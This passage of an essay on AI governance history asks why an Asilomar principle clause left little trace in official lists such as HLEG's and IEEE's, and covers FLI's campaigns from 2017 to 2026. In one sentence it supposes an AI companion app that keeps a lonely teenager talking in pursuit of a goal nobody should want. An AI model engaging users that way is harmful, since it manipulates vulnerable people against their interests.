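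IEEE dropped the chapter on general AI from *Ethically Aligned Design* even though alignment supporters had chaired the committee that wrote it. This is further evidence against the idea that the clause left little trace because alignment supporters were absent. They were present in HLEG too, and there, at least, they faced strong opposition under rules that favoured deletion.

### The reputation of the Asilomar list

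Daniel Greene, Anna Lauren Hoffmann and Luke Stark analysed prominent statements of values for AI in *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019). They argued that such statements borrowed the language of critics but fitted it into a narrow, expert-driven view of ethics in which the technology was inevitable. Much of their criticism applies to Asilomar's invitation-only conference.

But Greene, Hoffmann and Stark were criticising a whole movement. If most statements on AI ethics had an expert-led tone, that tone cannot explain why official drafters took up some ideas and not others. HLEG was itself a group of experts chosen by officials, although it held a public consultation before it finished.

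Asilomar's connection with existential risk set it apart more clearly, but the people who wrote and compared lists did not avoid Asilomar. AI4People and Jessica Fjeld's team at Harvard both used Principle 16, on human control, and the Commission appointed one of FLI's founders to HLEG.

Floridi's case is the most useful test of whether the objection was to FLI or to the subject. He chaired the AI4People committee, which drew on the Asilomar list in 2018, so he was evidently willing to use a list from FLI. Within months, he was reportedly threatening to leave HLEG over its passage on long-term concerns, the subject he objected to.

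The list's reputation is therefore a weak explanation for why this clause left little trace. Its origin may have led some readers to associate the clause with superintelligence despite its heading, but this is a version of the argument about future systems, and no drafter is known to have said it. The two sides also had more in common than their dispute suggested. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) proposed replacing the division between "presentists" and "futurists" with one between people who develop AI out of intellectual interest and people who want it to benefit society. HLEG and the Asilomar drafters would both belong to the second group.

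### FLI's other priorities

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was able to do some policy work before most of the lists came out. When California endorsed the principles in August 2018, FLI had an AI Policy Lead, Jessica Cussins, and FLI encouraged other governments to support all 23.

But it did not single out the clause. Cussins called for norms that would counteract "dangerous race dynamics" and centre on trust, security and the common good. The announcement's examples of AI's effects on society were facial recognition, drone surveillance and targeted disinformation, which all concern what people do with AI. FLI also recommended other standards in its 2019 letter to the Californian legislature. It was campaigning against autonomous weapons as well, with the short film *Slaughterbots* in 2017 and a pledge for companies and researchers in 2018.

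The Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran its bigger campaigns later. In March 2023 it held three rounds of consultation for a joint submission to the United Nations on the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy. *GDC submission 25 Stakeholders in the field of Artificial Intelligence* lists FLI's UN representative, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, as its contact. In the same month FLI published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The Asilomar principle quoted in the letter was Principle 20, on the importance of advanced AI, and the letter mentioned alignment only as one of eight properties that research should improve. In October 2025 FLI organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

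FLI's work in 2026 has been just as varied. In March, Florida's governor directed state agencies to work with FLI on harm from AI companion apps, including training for crisis counsellors. In September, FLI cosponsored a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials called for negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty. The work on companion apps is the most relevant to the clause, since an app that keeps a lonely teenager talking may be pursuing a goal nobody should want. But the clause as adopted would probably not cover these apps, because they mostly talk.

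FLI's later demands cannot explain why the clause left little trace in the six official lists, because all six were finished before the open letter of March 2023, and five of them by the end of 2021. Its earlier record is more relevant. FLI does not seem to have made the clause a priority with governments in the first place, and instead promoted the whole list of principles or asked for other things. A determined campaign might have put the clause in front of more drafters. But one of FLI's founders was already a member of HLEG when it wrote its list in 2019, and that did not keep even a footnote in the text.
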